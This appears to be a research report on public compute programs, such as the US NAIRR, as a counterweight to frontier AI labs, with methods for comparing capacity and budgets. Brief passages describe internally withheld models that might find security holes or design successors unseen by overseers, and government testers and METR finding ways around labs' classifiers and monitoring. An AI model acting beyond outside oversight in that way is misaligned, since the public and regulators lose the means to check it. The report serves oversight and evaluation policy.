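# Public compute programs as a counterweight to private frontier AI labs

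## What public compute is and what a counterweight would have to do

Public compute is computing power for AI that a government pays for, in whole or in part, and allocates by public rules. "Compute" is shorthand for the chips that do the calculations and the software and buildings they need. A government may fund a supercomputer for a state laboratory or vouchers that researchers spend with a commercial cloud company. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a survey of such schemes for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, counts both as public compute.

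Public compute is older than the AI boom. American defense money paid for much of the early development of supercomputers, and governments later ran national machines for weather forecasting, climate research and nuclear weapons simulation. Companies now operate the leading AI machines, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes government and academic laboratories as reduced to a supporting role. Some advocates and legislators want public compute to act as a counterweight to the frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models. These supporters don't all mean the same thing by "counterweight."

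### Why AI takes so many chips

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and training sets them. The model takes in an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, and makes a guess. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the next guess better. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples. The arithmetic in each step is simple, but there is far too much of it for one processor, so developers spread it over graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once.

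Pre-training, the first and most compute-intensive stage, lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts. Post-training, which refines the model for particular uses, needs fewer chips and more human labor. A training run is the continuous computation that produces a model. Its chips have to keep exchanging results, so a thousand small university clusters are a poor substitute for one big one, although newer methods for training across separate sites have reduced this problem somewhat.

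Inference means running a trained model to get answers or work from it. A single answer takes little computing power, but serving a billion users takes a lot. Newer "reasoning" models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, so the same model often does better on hard problems when it is given more compute. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between inference and research and development. Anyone who wants to use or test a strong model therefore needs a supply of chips, even if they never train one themselves.

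A few companies hold most of this capacity, mainly because it is so expensive. Developing a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars, and the firms best placed to spend that much already ran the world's data centers. The research group Epoch AI found that the five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent it from cloud companies. Heavy demand also keeps chip prices high, and universities lack the budgets to buy or rent a state-of-the-art cluster, according to an essay in Lawfare.

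Compute is also easy to restrict. An owner can meter a chip's use by the second and deny anyone access, which is much harder to do with an idea or a published program. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that private enclosure is therefore the default for compute and that sharing it takes deliberate effort.

### The worry about withheld models

A developer that has finished a model can publish the weights so that anyone can download and run it, which makes it an open-weight model. It can keep the weights and sell access over the internet, as the frontier labs usually do. Or it can use the model only internally, which makes it a withheld model. People who complain about concentration in AI often assume the second case, in which a few firms are very powerful but everyone else can at least rent what they have built. Concentration is a more serious worry when firms withhold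 their models and others can no longer rent them.

Frontier labs increasingly use their own models to do AI research, so the lab with the best model gets the most help in building the next one. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this a "winner takes all" dynamic and expect companies to cut back on outside releases for competitive gain. Releasing a model also helps rivals, who can train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) recount Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude in this way. A lab can prevent this by keeping its best model internal.

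If a lab did this for a year or two, regulators, universities and voters would judge AI by the weaker models they can see. Meanwhile, the lab would have a system that might be finding security holes in other people's software or designing its own successor, and no accountable body could match that system or check what it does. In the bad outcome Stix and colleagues describe, power builds up undetected by outsiders until it disrupts democratic institutions, and all of this could happen without anyone breaking a law.

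When Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025, this was mostly a forecast. Mills (2026) reports in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies now have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside them are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal for good. Her more than two dozen sources are anonymous, and no outsider can measure the gap they describe. But some of the evidence is public. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

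According to Mills, companies withhold models mostly out of fear. Many employees think the models are too dangerous to release, and if they are right, withholding them may be the responsible choice. This makes the problem harder, because the obvious remedy of forcing companies to release everything could do real damage. But withholding models still leaves outsiders uninformed about them, and an Anthropic spokesperson conceded to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

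Outsiders get some information about how developers use their models internally. A California law, SB 53, requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for a description of how a developer uses each model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither specifies what a company must disclose about its internal deployments. Companies sometimes volunteer more, as Anthropic did when it published detailed test results for its Mythos model before releasing it. Still, developers decide most of what outsiders learn. Users of a public product also notice faults and complain about them, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that internal use produces no such signals.

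Open-weight models are sometimes offered as the answer because nobody can withdraw them once they are released. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best of them trailed closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026. That lag would be fairly comfortable if it were the whole gap, but the comparison excludes models without known test scores. If Mills's sources are right, open-weight models are further behind the best existing system, by an unknown amount.

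### Three goals and how to tell whether a program has reached them

Public compute could address this situation in three different ways: (a) widen access for academic research, (b) give public bodies enough capacity to test models and study their safety independently, or (c) let a public body train models at or near the frontier. Advocates and governments often don't distinguish between these, but a program can do very well on one and contribute nothing to the others.

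**(a) Research access.** A Stanford policy brief quoted in Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* said that no university can build a system on a par with industry's. But Davies and Vipra's interviewees said that researchers usually need only a small cluster of GPUs, often with more help with software and training than traditional supercomputing centers offer. Programs typically grant access in GPU-hours (one AI chip used for one hour), through an allocation process that determines who may use the machines, for what and for how long.

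The number of projects a program supports is weak evidence of success, because the program may be supplying people who would have found chips anyway. Davies and Vipra warn that the benefits can keep going to a small group who already know how to use public machines. Stronger evidence would be grants to people whose institutions have no cluster, and published results that those people could not have produced on the equipment they had. Grantees should also be free to publish findings that embarrass the funder. Brandi Geurkink, who directs the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that independence from government needs safeguards just as independence from companies does.

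A program could pass all of this without a frontier lab ever noticing.

**(b) Independent testing and safety research.** Part of this work needs only chips. In Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025), Stella Biderman of the nonprofit EleutherAI says her group built its own models from scratch to study how to stop a model from giving bioweapon instructions, because commercial frontier models are too closed for such experiments. EleutherAI runs on grants and donated cloud services, and public machines could support more such research.

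Public GPUs alone are not enough to test a company's best model, because the weights sit on servers the company controls. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) argues more generally that independent evaluation requires access to the platforms on which companies' models run. A tester needs the lab's permission or a legal right of access. It also needs enough inference compute to run the model as intensively as its developer does, since a reasoning model given too little compute can look weaker than it is.

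There are partial precedents. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters meant to block harmful use, and the testers found ways around them. In each case the company chose to cooperate and helped decide what the testers saw.

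The evidence for goal (b) would be a public body that examines the most capable model each frontier lab uses internally, even if the lab has not released it, soon after the lab starts using it. The body would choose its own tests and report without needing the lab's approval. A smaller step might still count as progress. For example, Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose what share of their internal inference goes to the models that do their research and engineering, which would help outsiders estimate how strong those models are.

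**(c) A public model near the frontier.** *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025) calls on governments to ensure that at least one fully open-source model approaches the capabilities of the best proprietary systems. In the paper, "fully open-source" means that the developer publishes the code, training data and documentation as well as the weights, which is more than an open-weight model offers.

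Developing a frontier model takes far more compute than its final training run. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models made up about 10 percent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and other research. They estimate the share at 12 percent for Z.ai and 23 percent for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. A public laboratory that could afford only one frontier-sized run would have to get it right with almost no experiments to guide it.

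A follower should be able to skip some experiments by copying what has worked for the leaders. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu call the evidence from only three companies inconclusive. Any saving depends on seeing the leaders' work. If the leaders withhold their best models, followers have less to copy, so goal (c) becomes more expensive in the same situation that makes people want it.

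To act as a counterweight, a public body would have to decide what gets trained and who may use the result. Lending a public machine to a start-up that keeps its model doesn't qualify. The public model should trail the best private one by only months, on tests that neither developer wrote, and should stay that close over several generations, because a single good model is soon outdated. Public control alone is not enough. Sieker and colleagues class Spain's Alia as public in its data, model and computing infrastructure, but still find a "striking lack" of viable public or open alternatives to the leading systems.

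Even complete success here would not fully resolve the original worry. A government with its own frontier model would know much better what such models can do, but it still wouldn't know what a particular company had built and kept private. To learn how far its model lagged behind a withheld one, the government would need the access that goal (b) calls for.

### Who wants a counterweight and who doubts it

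Technologists, academics and legislators from both parties have argued for public compute. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, asks for a public option that would balance corporate AI without replacing it. Natalie Foster of the Economic Security Project, in CalMatters' *If California actually wants to lead on AI*, compares public compute to the Postal Service. Hyperdimensional's *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure* also supports the idea, but insists that companies should be free to keep their research secret. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI led the academic call for a national program. The California state senator Scott Wiener included a public cluster in an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, and Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, have sponsored a bill to make the national program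 permanent. AI Now Institute's *Democratize AI?* (2021) objected that such a program would have to license its machines from the same large companies and so would entrench them. Free-market critics, whom a Stanford group answers in The Hill, think commercial cloud credits are enough. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, doubts that governments can hire AI specialists cheaply or build anything without private partners. Some of this disagreement is about goals. AI Now faulted the national program for failing to reduce corporate power, while the Stanford group defended it as a way to broaden research access, and both could be right. Lockwood's point about hiring weakens (c) much more than (a).

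### The programs, from the least ambitious to the most

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers time on machines and cloud services that federal agencies and companies already have. California is still assessing computing resources and workforce needs across the state for CalCompute, its planned public cluster, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). New York's Empire AI is a consortium of universities that builds and shares its own machines. The UK's AI Research Resource similarly provides national supercomputers for AI work. The European Union already opens its public supercomputers to AI developers through "AI Factories" and plans much larger "gigafactories", in which public money would buy time on privately run machines. Proposals for a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle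 physics laboratory, go furthest, because governments would jointly hire researchers and train advanced models themselves. The group Public AI (2025) is promoting such a multilateral laboratory, called "Airbus for AI".

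## Measuring the gap between a public program and a frontier lab

Governments and labs both report the size of their machines inconsistently, in chips, megawatts, exaflops or money. To compare the two, an auditor has to put both in one unit and then work out how much of what a government announced a single project can use. This takes four steps: converting the chips to H100-equivalents, excluding those that aren't installed yet, excluding those that public users can't get, and finding the largest block that one project can hold at once, and for how long. A hypothetical national machine with 40,000 chips will show how much each step takes away.

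### From an announcement to a block of chips

One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI, in *AI Chip Users* (2026), takes the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second, at its peak and on paper, and divides it by the H100's number, which is 1,979 trillion. ("8-bit" means that each number in the calculation takes up eight binary digits, which is coarse but good enough for much AI work.) For a machine with several types of chip, the total is

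H100-equivalents = sum over chip types of (number of chips × 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion).

Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's Trainium2 is equivalent to about two-thirds of an H100, and Nvidia's GB200 is equivalent to 2.53 H100s. For chips that can't do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch uses the 16-bit figure. If the invented program's 40,000 chips are GB200s, it has announced about 101,000 H100-equivalents.

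Computing speeds are comparable only when measured at the same numerical precision. An H100 does about half as many operations per second at 16 bits as at 8, and about a thirtieth as many at 64 bits, the precision that supercomputer rankings have traditionally used. A ministry that compares its new machine's 8-bit exaflops with an older machine's 64-bit exaflops can make the new one look thirty times faster than it is. Chipmakers also often advertise a "sparse" figure that is twice as high, but a chip reaches it only when half the numbers it multiplies are zeros in a regular pattern. Epoch uses the ordinary "dense" figure.

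Some announcements give only megawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the mix of Nvidia chips in use at the end of 2025 at about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt of power drawn by the computing equipment. A whole facility, including cooling, draws 1.1 to 1.7 times as much, so a "100-megawatt data center" might hold 94,500 H100-equivalents if the figure covers only the computing equipment, or as few as 56,000 if it covers the whole facility.

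The H100-equivalent is a crude unit because it leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, which can matter more than arithmetic speed when a model is running rather than training. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) found that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A program with the newest chips may therefore be better equipped for testing models than its total in H100-equivalents suggests. The unit is still good enough for a first estimate of size because the gaps are very large.

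The next step is to separate installed chips from promised ones. Even a purchased chip may be idle. Chipmakers book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, not the company that will run the servers (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Owners*). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. A government's announcement may also include machines that nobody has ordered.

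The same rule has to apply to the labs, whose announcements are just as optimistic. In Epoch AI's data on large data centers, several of OpenAI's "Stargate" sites still had no computing capacity in early 2026. One of them, in the United Arab Emirates, is supposed to hold 2 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. If the invented program has installed 10,000 of its 40,000 chips, it has 25,300 H100-equivalents, and the other 76,000 are still only planned.

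The next step is to count only the share of capacity open to public users. Even within one company, a lab may not be able to use all the chips the company owns. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which Epoch AI thinks roughly 3.4 million were running. Its lab, Google DeepMind, used a bit less than half of the running chips, and the rest went to cloud customers and other Google products. A public machine can similarly lose capacity to a weather service, a defense ministry or a company that paid for part of the building. If the invented program reserves 40 percent of its time for users like these, about 15,200 H100-equivalents remain.

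Finally, if the rules let one project hold at most 2,000 chips for at most 60 days, the most it could use at once would be 5,060 H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of what the government announced.

### Why the block decides whether a training run is possible

In a training run, every adjustment to the model builds on the one before. A thousand projects with a thousand GPU-hours each have used a million GPU-hours between them, but they haven't done anything like one run of a million GPU-hours. Ignoring losses in efficiency, a run takes

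duration = GPU-hours the run needs ÷ chips in the block,

with both in H100 terms. In 2024 Meta trained its model Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, with about twice the computation that went into GPT-4. A run that kept 16,000 H100s busy for two months would need 23 million GPU-hours. On the invented program's block it would take 190 days, and the project has to leave after 60.

If the program instead gave one project its entire public share, 15,200 H100-equivalents, the same run would take about nine weeks on the same hardware. Every other user would get nothing during that time, which is hard to defend for a program that exists to serve many researchers.

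The limit on time is easier to work around than the limit on size. A project can save its half-trained model and resume at its next turn, although it loses months if the queue is long. If its block is too small, training across separate sites helps somewhat, but only if the program can give the project several sites at the same time.

For private labs, the closest equivalent to a largest block is the largest single data center. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 was the largest in September 2024, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Meta's Prometheus site had reached about 760,000 by late May 2026. Epoch expected another SpaceXAI site, Colossus 2, to pass a million in July 2026 and a Google site to reach 2 million in October 2027. These figures are upper limits on a block, since several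 companies may share a site (Colossus 2 has three users). Still, the invented program's block is less than 1 percent of Prometheus's capacity.

### What the labs have

The best public estimates of the labs' capacity come from Epoch AI, which published them in September 2026. They cover all the computing power each lab used at the end of 2025, regardless of who owned it.

| Lab | Median estimate, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
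|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Some of these estimates are more reliable than others. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of its data centers at the end of each year: 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from these figures using Nvidia's sales mix. As a check, it worked backward from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion and got 1.64 million, very close to the estimate based on power.

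The figure for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, its competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have grown late in the year, or its Amazon and Google chips may be cheaper. For DeepMind and Meta, Epoch has to guess how the parent company divides its chips between the lab and other uses such as advertising, and it calls its own assumption about Meta "vibe-sy." Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more computing capacity.

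For judging a public program, this uncertainty matters less than it seems to. The invented program's installed chips come to 1.5 percent of OpenAI's median, and across the whole 90 percent range they come to somewhere between 1.2 and 2 percent. The choice of which public figure to use makes much more difference:

| Invented program | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 |
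|---|---|---|
| Announced | 101,200 | 5.8% |
| Installed | 25,300 | 1.5% |
| Open to public users | 15,200 | 0.9% |
| Largest block for one project | 5,060 | 0.3% |

The medians for the five labs add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 38 percent of the 16 million that were probably running worldwide, or about half if only 12 million were. According to Epoch AI, the hyperscalers' share of ownership rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent in late 2025. Adding the labs' share of use to the hyperscalers' share of ownership would count some chips twice, because a chip that OpenAI rents from Microsoft is included in both.

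All of these numbers are a year old, which is a long time in this field. In May 2026 Epoch AI cited forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, which it took to imply roughly another fourfold rise in computing capacity. That would give OpenAI about 7 million H100-equivalents around now. Chip deliveries make growth on that scale plausible. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped Google's TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than OpenAI's whole fleet at the start of the year.

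### What the labs use it for

A lab's total compute includes the chips that serve its customers, but a public research program has no customers. Comparing totals therefore makes the program look worse for research than it is. In 2025, OpenAI used half its compute, about 900,000 H100-equivalents, for research and development. Most of Anthropic's compute spending that year went to research and training.

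Final training runs are a much smaller part. Denain and Wu estimate that they took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If the share was the same in 2025, they used the equivalent of very roughly 90,000 H100s running all year. Labs don't spread a run evenly over a year, though, and if OpenAI did all its final training in three months, those runs would have taken up roughly 360,000 H100-equivalents during that time.

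The hypothetical program's 25,300 installed H100-equivalents equal 1.5 percent of OpenAI's total compute, 2.8 percent of its research compute, or 28 percent of the compute it uses for final training runs, averaged over the year. A government might prefer to publish the 28 percent figure, but it would be badly misleading because the final run depends on the experiments that came before it. According to Epoch AI, a lab with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-sized runs at once.

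For a program that wants to train frontier models, the fairest comparison is with a lab's research and development compute. Even this probably understates the gap a little, because a lab can move chips from customers to research when it needs to, while a program whose machines are already full of research has no such reserve. The lab may not be able to move chips that a cloud company uses to serve the lab's models to its own customers, though. Including or excluding those chips could change the OpenAI and Anthropic totals by 10 to 25 percent, according to Epoch AI.

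Research and inference are also becoming harder to separate, because a coding agent that sets up an experiment is doing both. OpenAI's researchers now hand much of their work to coding agents, and the value of this use was doubling roughly every month when Epoch AI measured it in October 2026.

### Comparing budgets

Spending figures are easier to find than chip counts, but also easier to misread. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple what it spent in 2025. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. The company spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts the latest quarter at an annual rate of close to $40 billion and estimates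 that OpenAI's spending is growing more slowly, tripling each year.

Some of Anthropic's jump in spending reflects higher prices rather than more chips. The third-quarter bill included $5 billion of short-term compute, which cost far more than the same capacity would have under multi-year contracts, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). A public program funded one year at a time could easily end up paying short-term prices too.

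The most common mistake in comparing spending is to use amounts that cover different lengths of time. A government that announces $1 billion over five years has $200 million a year, which is 0.4 percent of OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026, not the 2 percent that the full announcement suggests. Comparing a lab's multiyear commitments with a science ministry's annual budget overstates the gap instead. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing showed $542 billion to $567 billion in compute and infrastructure commitments, and an amended version a week later raised total commitments to more than $895 billion, but some of the contracts last up to 20 years. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that about $448 billion falls due before the end of 2030, which averages a little over $100 billion a year.

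The number of H100-equivalents a public program can rent around the clock is its yearly rental budget divided by the hourly price of one H100-equivalent and by 8,760, the number of hours in a year. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $1.20 to $1.50 an hour for very large, long contracts in late 2025. At $1.50, $200 million a year would rent about 15,200 H100-equivalents. GPU-hour prices had risen about 30 percent by May 2026, and at the resulting $1.95, the same budget would rent about 11,700.

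The purchase price of a machine covers several years of use, but not electricity or the people who run it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the hardware cost of the 200,000 chips that Colossus had in March 2025 at $7 billion, or about $35,000 a chip. If a government reports a purchase and a lab reports rent, an auditor should spread the purchase price over the machine's working life and add the running costs before comparing the two.

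### Whether the gap is closing

A program can double in size every year and still fall behind. Suppose it starts with capacity P and a lab with capacity L, and that the program grows by a factor g each year and the lab by a factor h. After n years they have P × gⁿ and L × hⁿ, so

relative size after n years = (P ÷ L) × (g/h)ⁿ.

The hypothetical program holds 1.5 percent of OpenAI's capacity. If it installs its remaining 30,000 chips on schedule over two years, its capacity quadruples, so g is 2. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and if this continues, h is 4. The program's relative size is then multiplied by (2/4)², or one quarter, and drops below 0.4 percent. It never reaches the 5.8 percent that the announcement seemed to imply, because that figure compares the program's future machine with OpenAI's past one. To stay at 1.5 percent, it would need 160,000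 chips in total.

With h at 3, the result is a little over 0.6 percent, so the exact growth rate of the labs doesn't change the conclusion much. Buying one machine and then waiting hurts a public program most. Between purchases g is 1, so against a lab that triples every year, a machine's relative size falls to 1/81 of its starting value after four years.

I would not run the formula forward for ten years, of course.

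The labs can outgrow the rest of the industry only until they hold most of its capacity. In Epoch AI's example, two leading labs start with 20 percent of the world's capacity and quadruple theirs every year while the world's triples. Within five years they would have about 80 percent, and after that they could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Supply growth has already slowed. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. For a long forecast, it is better to multiply the ratios year by year, g₁/h₁ × g₂/h₂ and so on, with h falling over time.

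A slower h helps a public program only if its own budget keeps growing. AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so a flat budget gives a g of about 1.3, far below any plausible h for the next few years. A program with a shrinking share may still be useful, because the cost of reaching any level of capability is also falling.

### Five questions for every program

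A public program needs more than size to be a counterweight to a private frontier lab. The same five questions apply to each program, whether it lends out a few hundred chips or plans to build a laboratory.

1. **Capacity.** How many H100-equivalents has the program installed, how many of them can public users get, and what is the largest block one project can hold? An auditor should put a date on each number and compare it with a lab's number from the same date. If the program gives only a count of users or projects, its capacity is unknown.

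2. **Committed money.** How much has a legislature appropriated or an agency contracted, over how many years, and how much depends on a later budget? Private co-funding counts only once the company has signed. It also matters whether the money covers electricity, repairs and the next machine, since a program with funds for a single purchase has a g of 1 from the day it opens.

3. **Control.** Who owns the chips, and who can turn a user away? Renting can leave even a very rich customer exposed. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its compute and compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs," and Forlini describes its plan to set up data centers of its own in response. A public program that rents from the same companies needs a contract that guarantees its capacity when supplies are short, including for work the supplier may dislike,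 such as testing the supplier's own models.

4. **Allocation.** Who chooses the projects, by what published rules, and for how long? Small grants to many people suit academic research. An independent tester needs a reserved block at short notice, because a test that waits six months in a queue will examine an outdated model. Training a frontier model means giving most of a machine to one team for months, so an auditor should check whether the rules allow this at all and who would have the authority to approve it.

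5. **Staff.** How many people does the program employ who can keep a large training run going, or design a serious test of somebody else's model? Chips don't organize themselves into a working system. Anthropic's prospectus describes software that assigns work to different chips across several cloud companies, and says it took "years of significant investment to build." A program can have excellent machines and still depend on the labs, or on their former employees, to use them well.

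## Sharing out existing machines in the US National AI Research Resource

The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) has no large machine of its own. Federal agencies and companies contribute time on computers they already run, along with cloud credits, software, datasets and access to models. Researchers apply for a share of these resources. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, leads the program with 13 other agencies and 28 companies and nonprofits.

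The contributions are very uneven. According to NSF's list, Nvidia gives $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing time on its DGX Cloud, and Microsoft gives $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offers up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and social effects. Anthropic gives ten researchers working on climate change access to its model Claude. The Department of Energy lent time on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee.

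### From a task force to an operations center

Congress asked for a plan in 2020. A task force of 12 experts from government, universities and private organizations delivered one in January 2023 and put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI prompted a pilot, according to GovTech's *2 Years Into NAIRR Pilot, Shared Infrastructure Boosts AI Innovation*, and NSF opened it in January 2024. The pilot started with what agencies already owned and what companies would donate, so it could begin with far less money than the task force had proposed.

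The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) announced the first users that May. The pilot's term ran only to January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. NSF kept it going, and on September 1, 2026 it announced an operations center to turn the pilot into a lasting service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. By the time of the announcement, the program had supported over 800 research projects, according to NSF. Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026) gives a figure of about 900, but counts educators as well as research teams.

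### How much computing power NAIRR has

An outdated estimate of NAIRR's size is still cited. In 2024 CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, added up the federal machines in the pilot and got 3.77 exaflops at 16-bit precision, or roughly 5,000 H100s. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a post by the grant-writing software company Granted, repeats this figure as if it were current and credits it to NSF. But Summit made up 87.5 percent of that capacity, and Oak Ridge planned to shut it down in October 2024. Without Summit, the remaining machines were equivalent to about 600 H100s.

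The pool has newer chips now, but it is still small. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, 2026) lists the chips in each federally supported machine as of January 2026. Five machines have a total of 1,360 H100-generation chips, and the largest of the five has 608. The pool also has about 870 A100s (an older Nvidia chip with roughly a third of an H100's computing power) and over a thousand weaker chips. Together, these chips are equivalent to about 1,750 H100s. ACCESS's *Investing in the Future of Research* describes another 272 recent chips that NSF bought for NAIRR users at the national supercomputing center in Illinois, which Dahan's list may omit. Including them would bring the total to only about 2,000 H100-equivalents, a little over 0.1% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

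Most of these machines also serve other scientists. According to ACCESS, the two Illinois machines, Delta and DeltaAI, provide 2.6 million A100-equivalent GPU-hours a year to NAIRR projects. That equals about 300 A100s running around the clock, or roughly 95 H100-equivalents. The two machines together hold more than 600 H100-equivalents.

Donated capacity is harder to count because companies describe it in different ways. The cloud company Voltage Park promised NSF one million H100 GPU-hours, which equals 114 H100s running for a year. Cerebras, a chipmaker, offered access to systems of up to 4 exaflops, more than CSET's total for the federal machines. But NSF's list doesn't include the number of hours or the numerical precision, which are needed to add this offer to other capacity.

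In July 2026, TACC's *Opening The Future of Science* (2026) announced that 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs were running in Horizon, a new NSF supercomputer in Texas. At 2.53 H100-equivalents each, they come to about 10,100, several times the rest of the federal pool. But Horizon is open to all fields of science, and NAIRR gets only part of it. TACC's *LCCF Allocations* mentions a separate NAIRR route onto the machine without giving its size. Granted, a vendor, says on its blog that this route gives selected teams the use of thousands of GPUs. That would make it by far the largest block NAIRR has ever offered, but a vendor's blog is weak evidence for such a large claim.

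### What one project can get

Most projects ask for very little by the standards of a frontier lab. In a training session for applicants, *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, Michael and Middelkoop (2025) presented two requests as good examples. One, which they called excellent, was for 50,000 GPU-hours, about what six chips provide in a year, plus some time on a machine with Intel's AI chips. The other was for $16,000 of use of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also showed a poorly justified request for time on a Texas machine that worked out at 72,000 GPU-hours, enough to occupy all 48 of the machine's A100s for two months.

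Some grants are even smaller. The group of David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, got 5,000 hours on the same Texas machine, according to NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*.

In 2024, applicants could request any amount of computing, on one machine or several, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*. One large allocation went to *Hubble* (2025), a set of language models built to study how such models memorize their training data. The project used 200,000 GPU-hours on a cluster of 64 A100s that Nvidia donated. It may not be the largest NAIRR project. Summit's managers expected each NAIRR project there to need at least a fifth of the machine, or about 5,500 GPUs, though these were older and much slower than A100s.

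Hubble can still show how far a large NAIRR allocation is from a large training run. The comparison takes three steps.

1. Convert the allocation to H100 terms. An A100 does a little under a third of the work of an H100, so 200,000 A100-hours make about 63,000 H100-hours.
2. Compare that with the run. A run on the scale of Llama 3 405B needs about 23 million H100-hours, or 365 Hubble allocations.
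3. Check the block. The 64 A100s are worth about 20 H100s. At that size, ignoring losses in efficiency and the limits of memory, the run would take 130 years.

In the first round of allocations on Horizon, TACC offered general users up to 500,000 node-hours over six months. Each node has two GPUs, so a project could get at most a million Blackwell GPU-hours, though TACC expects typical requests to be much smaller.

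| Computing time | H100-hours | Share of the 23-million-hour run |
|---|---|---|
| Hubble's allocation | 63,000 | 0.3% |
| Voltage Park's gift to all NAIRR projects | 1,000,000 | 4% |
| Largest general allocation on Horizon | 2,530,000 | 11% |
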